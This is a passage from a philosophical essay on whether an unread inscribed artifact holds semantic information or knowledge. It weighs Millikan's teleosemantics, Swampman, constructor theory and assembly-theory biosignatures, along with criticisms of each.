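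*On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (Lekić, Zoofaghari et al., 2025) shows how easily another goal can replace survival. The paper lists several measures of viability from earlier studies, including the share of simulated bacteria still alive and the share of a planet's habitable area covered by life. It then models a cancer cell taking up a drug, and replaces viability with a measure of how well the drug works. The mathematics is much the same, but the goal is now the doctors' and conflicts with the cell's survival.

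### The artifact needs nothing

An artifact drifting through space doesn't need to be correlated with its surroundings to last. If we swapped it with another inscribed stone a thousand light years away, both stones would last about as long as before. The same is true of the ordinary rock, so the artifact and the rock both have a value of zero and no semantic information. The never-read tables and the lost map also have a value of zero.

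Adding a reader changes this. Suppose each ship in a fleet has an accurate chart of the coast it is bound for. If we shuffle the charts among the ships, more ships will run aground, so the system of ship and chart has semantic information about the coast. The artifact is harder to test this way because we can't shuffle the laws of physics. We could instead replace its inscription with a false one and see whether a civilisation that relied on it built reactors that failed. This tests for the same kind of dependence, though it isn't scrambling in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense. Replacing one ordinary rock with another would make no difference to the reactors.

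Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to define information that matters *to* a system. Nothing matters to a carved stone, so their measure correctly gives it a value of zero. But the measure doesn't work as a definition of what an object holds, because it can't distinguish an unread physics text from an unread stone. To distinguish them, we have to consider the stone and a finder together, or ask what a finder of a stated kind would gain from the stone. The artifact then does differ from the rock, in its relation to the finder.

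This definition is also very sensitive to the finder's situation. The artifact wouldn't improve a civilisation's chance of survival if its star was about to explode, even if its scientists read and understood the whole inscription the day before. They would surely have learned some physics, so learning can't consist in an increased chance of survival. Including goals other than survival makes this less of a problem, since the scientists might have wanted to understand physics before they died. But then almost any content is useful to somebody, and the definition depends entirely on the finder's goals.

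### Whether a goal is a physical fact

Flint's requirements allow a definition to mention goals only if it can explain them in physical terms. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can do this without making arbitrary choices. They describe an agent as something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue it. They argue that each of these properties depends on a prior choice, such as where to draw the boundary or which variables to include in a causal model.

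The triviality argument about messages also applies to goals, which seem especially easy to attribute. One could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Abel and colleagues point out that any behaviour is consistent with a goal under which every outcome is equally good. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore add further principles, such as preferring simple goals.

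*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depended on a frame of reference, it would be a property of a perspective and not of the system. That follows only if the choice of frame is purely a matter of the observer's taste. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but a car's velocity is a physical fact once someone specifies the frame.

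Experiments can also rule out many goals. If we open a window, a working thermostat turns the heating up, and a broken one doesn't. This rules out constant fuel use as the working one's goal and a warm room as the broken one's. But if we hold a candle under the working thermostat, it turns the heating off and the room goes cold. So it regulates the temperature of its own sensor, and the goal of a warm room belongs to whoever installed it.

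*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) gives a precise example of the same gap. A controller receives a random challenge, 0 or 1, and must produce a matching response. The signal passes from a sensor to an internal memory, then to an action, and finally to the response, with some chance of error at each step. The paper proves that a controller that succeeds more than half the time must transmit information at every step. A success rate of 78.8% requires at least about 0.25 bits per step.

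LuValle and colleagues then build a second controller that is identical except that it always reverses its action. With error rates of 10%, 5% and 10%, the original succeeds 78.8% of the time and the reversed one 21.2%, yet each step transmits the same amount of information in both. No measure of that information could therefore show which controller works properly. Only the requirement that the response match the challenge, which they specified separately, determines this, and under the opposite requirement the reversed controller would be the one that works properly.

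For an organism, survival might set the requirement. If matching responses keep it alive and reversed ones kill it, the two controllers differ physically, whichever one a scientist prefers. But this gives the organism only the goal of staying alive, and a honeybee that stings an intruder seems to have another. Biologists can explain the sting by how stinging helped earlier colonies, which requires looking at the bee's ancestry as well as its present state.

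## Origin, selection and persistence

The honeybee's ancestry may also determine what its signals mean. A forager that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of its dance from the vertical matches the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. Other bees follow the dance and fly in that direction. Bees still dance because interpreting the movements this way led their ancestors to food. A contrived enough decoder could turn the same movements into the laws of physics, but that interpretation would not explain why the dance has persisted.

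### What the users of a sign evolved to do

The philosopher Ruth Millikan built a theory of content on facts like these, starting from what she calls a proper function. A heart's proper function is to pump blood, because earlier hearts pumped blood, which is part of why hearts exist now. Earlier hearts also made a thumping noise, but the noise did not help anything survive, so making it is not a proper function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on its history and not just on what it can do now.

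A sign has a producer and a consumer, which is whatever responds to it. For the bees' dance, the theory finds the content in three steps:

1. The consumers are the bees that follow the dance and then fly.
2. Their way of responding persisted because it often brought them to nectar.
3. On the occasions when it did so, there was nectar in the direction that matched the angle of the dance. That condition is the content of the dance.

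If there is no nectar in that direction, the dance is false. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* similarly identifies a representation's truth condition with the condition for which the behaviour it guides is appropriate. Correlation can't explain error, and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the ability to do so as an advantage of such theories. A representation's truth condition needn't hold most of the time. Most sperm never reach an egg, though that is their function, and most dances could be misleading as long as the accurate ones fed enough bees to keep the practice going.

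No observer has to choose how to decode a bee's dance, because bees were already responding to dances in their own way before there were any biologists to study them. A decoding that reads physics into the dance is wrong because no bee has ever used it to guide its flight.

But a signal's history doesn't always determine a single content. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* gives this as the main objection to such theories. When a small dark thing moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal and its tongue shoots out. The signal could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", since all three were usually present together when frogs fed. Millikan's focus on the signal's consumers helps rule out "small dark moving thing", because such a thing is of no use to the frog's stomach unless it is food. That still leaves "fly" and "food", but Putnam's rock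 allowed far more interpretations.

An account that explains function by selection has to be extended to cover human writing, because people constantly write sentences that were not copied from earlier ones. Millikan allows for derived functions. A chameleon may turn a shade that no chameleon has been before, and the new shade still has the function of matching the animal's background, because that is what the colour-changing mechanism is for. Similarly, a new sentence gets its content from words and grammar with a history of use, and an inscription can get a function from its maker's purpose.

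On this theory, the never-read tables and the lost map have content, and the rock has none. The theory also implies that the disc enciphered with a one-time pad has the textbook's content. The bits alone don't determine which key is correct, but the owner enciphered the textbook for people who held a particular one.

The artifact is less straightforward, because its intended readers have no history as consumers of its signs. Its content has to come from the makers' use of the script, or from what they meant to convey. Either way, the content was fixed before any finder arrived, and it stays the same even if every finder misreads the stone. But it is then no longer a fact about the stone's present state. Flint wanted a definition that applied to a given region of space, and on Millikan's account, nobody could find the content of that region without also knowing what happened earlier, perhaps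 somewhere else.

### An ant, a swamp and a cracked stone

Putnam begins *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam argues that the ant hasn't depicted Churchill, because it has never seen him or his picture and didn't intend to depict anything. The same would be true if the trail had spelled out Churchill's name. Someone could photograph the trail and use it as a portrait, but that would give the trail a use it didn't have before.

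In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact physical duplicate. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house and appears to recognise his friends. Davidson held that it can't recognise people it has never met, and that its words don't mean what his did, because it never learned them.

Many people share the opposing intuition, described in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, that Swampman's states have content and any theory that denies this is mistaken. The paper lists Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Karen Neander among the targets of this objection. Millikan and Papineau have replied that they are explaining what representation is in the actual world, as chemists explained what water is, so intuitions about a being that will never exist carry little weight. This defence is reasonable for Swampman but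 works less well for Thompson's dot, since dots do sometimes land in the right place on a map.

Suppose that frost cracks a stone so that the cracks spell out a true law of physics in English. Millikan's theory gives the stone no content, whereas Thompson would say it holds knowledge, because she wanted to judge an inscription without knowing what had caused it. Anyone who defends the historical verdict must accept that two stones can be physically identical when only one has content, and that a reader who knows English but no physics could form the same true beliefs from either.

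Thompson's position also has a problem. If history is irrelevant, there is no reason to prefer the English reading of the cracks. The same shapes may form a false sentence in another language, or a recipe in a script that has not been invented yet. An engraver's intention would ordinarily settle which reading is right, but the cracks had no engraver. Thompson's measure does not settle it either, because it measures how much the stone helps to produce a text that the person applying the measure has already chosen.

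How the cracks in the stone formed also affects whether a finder has reason to believe the number they spell out. Suppose they form six digits that happen to match a physical constant nobody has measured. If chance made them, any of the million possible numbers was equally likely, whatever the constant's value. A finder who knows this has no reason to prefer the number on the stone to any other. A finder who mistakes the cracks for an engraving may come to believe the right value, but only by luck, like Dharmottara's traveller who walked towards a mirage and found water.

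The cracks could still have content, as a lucky guess does. But Thompson's verdict is less useful than she hoped, because anyone deciding whether to rely on an inscription needs evidence about its origin. If the inscription is long, the text itself provides that evidence. People who found a whole physics textbook could reasonably conclude that somebody had made it, though they would be wrong in the extremely unlikely case that frost had produced it.

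### Information that keeps itself in existence

The physicist David Deutsch, following Popper, also describes knowledge without reference to a knower, but defines it by what it does. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), knowledge is information that, once physically embodied in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to remain so. It survives noise, testing and criticism. Deutsch's example is a gene, which causes its surroundings to turn raw materials into another organism with the same gene.

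A constructor, in this theory, is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as a catalyst does. Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, argues that knowledge has to exist wherever complicated things are made accurately, provided that the laws of physics don't already contain designs for them. Her argument uses a car factory:

1. Nothing in nature turns ore into cars in one step, so the factory must follow a recipe made of simpler steps.
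2. The machines that carry out the steps could also build other things. What is specific to cars is in the recipe.
3. Everything wears out, so if the factory is to keep working, something must copy the recipe. The copying has to proceed blindly, one small unit at a time, or else it would need a further recipe.
4. Copying introduces errors, and correcting them requires units with separate permitted values, like letters. If every intermediate value were permitted, nothing would count as an error.

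Marletto calls the information in the recipe "knowledge", which she defines as information that can act as a constructor and cause itself to remain in physical form.

The argument also provides an example of a decoder that nobody had to choose, the ribosome. In a bacterium, the ribosome builds proteins by following genetic instructions, which also specify how to build the ribosome itself. Marletto notes that the recipe can leave out steps that happen spontaneously, such as a metal oxidising in air. So even a genome isn't a complete set of instructions, and ordinary chemistry does part of the decoding. However, the ribosome, like Millikan's bees, determines what the signs do whether or not anybody is watching.

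Deutsch accepts the many-universes interpretation of quantum theory, in which each possible outcome of an event occurs in some universe. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he compares two stretches of DNA that have the same sequence in one universe, one inside a gene and one with no function. Across nearby universes, mutations have altered the functionless stretch in many different ways, whereas natural selection has removed most changes to the gene. As a result, only the gene's sequence forms a regular structure across universes.

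This picture separates the artifact from a stone that cracked into the same shape. A slightly colder night would have cracked the stone differently, but careful makers would still have carved the same laws. We can make this comparison without believing in other universes, by asking what would have happened after a small disturbance. A similar question distinguished the ship's map from the traces on a Moon rock. But makers who had all learned the same false theory would have carved it just as reliably.

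### Crystals, chain letters and granite

Salt crystals would also look much the same in every nearby universe, and a growing crystal extends its own pattern, so persistence alone is too broad a test. Marletto's definition of information excludes many of these cases. A system carries information only if it could have been in another of a set of states, each of which can be copied. The basic arrangement of atoms in table salt isn't one of several patterns that a salt crystal could equally well pass on.

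Some crystals come closer, such as silicon carbide, which can stack its layers in many different orders and can repeat the order it started with as it grows. Marletto describes crystals as crude replicators, so inaccurate that they have no appearance of design and need no special explanation. That gives biologists a fair reason to treat crystals differently from genes, but her definition of knowledge doesn't mention design or set a minimum accuracy. A crystal that copies its stacking order may therefore have to count as having a very small amount of knowledge.

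False ideas raise a harder problem. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who fails to copy it can last for decades. It survives because most recipients don't criticise it, so it is little help for Deutsch to reply that it wouldn't survive criticism. Deutsch's discussion of the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved by replacing its parts, offers a better reply. According to *Constructor Theory*, the ideas that kept the ship going had to include knowledge of how to get Athenians to preserve those ideas and reject rivals. Similarly, the chain letter contains knowledge of how to get people to copy letters, even though its statement about luck is false.

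That reply is consistent, but it changes what the word "knowledge" covers. It counts the letter's unstated know-how as knowledge, but not the claims written in the letter. The question about the artifact was whether its inscription holds true content about physics, and an inscription can be good at getting copied without being true.

The artifact raises the opposite difficulty. It lasts because it is made of something like granite, and it would last equally well with nonsense carved on it. Until someone finds it, the laws of physics inscribed on it play no part in preserving the inscription. The same is true of the never-read tables. One reply is that Marletto requires only that the information *can* keep itself in existence. Finders who understood the inscription would copy it because it was useful and correct its errors by experiment, whereas they would soon throw away a list of random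 digits.

This makes knowledge a disposition, as it was for Popper, and whether something counts as knowledge again depends on which readers are chosen. A collector who likes striped pebbles will keep one safe because of its stripes and may pay an artist to copy them. In that environment, the stripes cause themselves to persist. Deutsch says that the environment must be "suitable", but that word has to be defined before it can exclude the collector.

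Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026), in *Tests of constructor theory*, describe the theory of knowledge as still under development. They propose exposing living or artificial self-maintaining systems to heat, radiation or chemical disturbance, and comparing how fast each deteriorates with how much knowledge it contains. They conjecture that systems that hold up better in noisy conditions must contain more knowledge. The tests must be restricted to self-maintaining systems because a boulder would outlast any bacterium in most of them. The tests would also need a separate measure of knowledge, for which the paper suggests stand-ins such as algorithmic complexity or the capacity to correct errors. A positive result would link persistence to one of those stand-ins, but researchers would still have to show that the stand-in measures knowledge.

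### A physical test for products of selection

If history matters, it would help to be able to detect it in the object. Assembly theory, which the chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker have developed with colleagues, is an attempt to do this for molecules. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be used again. The idea is easiest to see with strings of symbols. These examples come from Bieniawski (2026), in *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem*:

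| String | Assembly index |
|---|---|
| 01010101 | 3 |
| 00011101 | 6 |
| 64 zeros in a row | 6 |

The first string takes three steps because one can join 0 and 1, double the result to get 0101, and double that again. The second has the same number of zeros and ones but fewer pieces to reuse.

Under the theory, a high index is evidence of selection only when there are many identical copies, since a long random string also has a high index. Chance might produce one complicated molecule, but it is very unlikely to produce the same one thousands of times when vast numbers of equally complicated molecules are possible.

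Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, tested this experimentally. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and records the fragments as peaks, and in tests on more than 100 known compounds, the number of peaks rose with the index (correlation 0.89). They then analysed mixtures including bacteria, beer, whisky, minerals, laboratory "prebiotic soups" and a meteorite, some of them blind. Only material from living things gave values above about 15. Some whisky and a bay sediment scored lower, so a low score doesn't rule out life. They concluded that all molecules with a high index come from living or technological processes.

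Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, found exceptions in some minerals, which contain molecule-like clusters thought to form in water before the crystal does. The most complex cluster, in the rare mineral ilmajokite, has an index of 21 by the method Marshall and colleagues used and 18 by a stricter one. Hazen and colleagues calculated these values from crystal structures rather than detecting free clusters in a spectrometer, so the result counts more against the general claim than against the test as applied to organic samples. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) still describes a threshold above which nonliving processes cannot produce objects in large numbers.

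Another criticism is that the index isn't new. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that calculating it is a form of Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files, which save space by replacing repeated sequences with references to earlier copies. Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues (2024), in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant*, add that ordinary compression separates organic from inorganic compounds at least as well as the index does on the same data. They attribute the separation entirely to the length of the molecules, which the 2021 study didn't control for.

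*Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* defends the index by arguing that it depends on how an object is built up from reusable parts, not on how often each symbol occurs. Against a strict equivalence, Bieniawski points out that a string of 64 zeros and the string 012 repeated nine times both have an index of 6, but one Lempel–Ziv method scores them 18 and 11. But Ozelim and colleagues had said that their proof didn't concern any particular method and that the measures converge for long strings, so these two short strings don't settle the dispute. Bieniawski also cites a proof that the gap can grow without limit for one branch of the family. He agrees, though, that the index is a loose upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, and he builds on an earlier result that it equals the size of the smallest description of a certain restricted kind. Whether the index can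 detect life depends on the samples, whatever mathematical family it belongs to.

The defenders' latest data give some support to the charge about size. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, train a model to estimate the index from the data of the simpler spectrometers that many space missions will carry, and they keep the threshold of about 15. In their three databases, the number of bonds accounts for 64% to 74% of the variation in the index, on a logarithmic scale. Among molecules of equal size, natural products tend to have a *lower* index than compounds from a general chemical database. This may be partly because the general database includes many synthetic drugs, which Rutter and colleagues suggest could serve as signs of technology.

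### What a sign of making leaves out

The artifact would be hard to assess with this test because there is only one of it. Its script might still qualify, since the same intricate letter shapes would recur many times, and cracks don't repeat like that. Finders could reasonably conclude that somebody had made the marks. But a wallpaper pattern would also pass the test, and so would a textbook that got every law wrong.

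In a related argument about life, Ozelim and colleagues say that no measure of an object's own complexity can characterise selection, because selection involves a relation between an agent and its environment. This is true even if their mathematics is wrong. To apply Millikan's account, we need to know what a sign's users did with it and why that worked, and we can't learn this just from the fact that some process of selection took place. For example, the Linear A tablets were obviously made by clerks, but scholars still can't read them.

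Two inscriptions can have exactly the same assembly index even if one is true and the other false. Bieniawski notes that relabeling a string's symbols doesn't change its index. Suppose the artifact's script has single signs for "attract" and "repel", and a second stone carries the same text with those two signs swapped throughout. Both inscriptions have the same index, the same repetitions and equally good evidence of a maker. In the makers' language, the first correctly states that opposite charges attract, while the second states that they repel.
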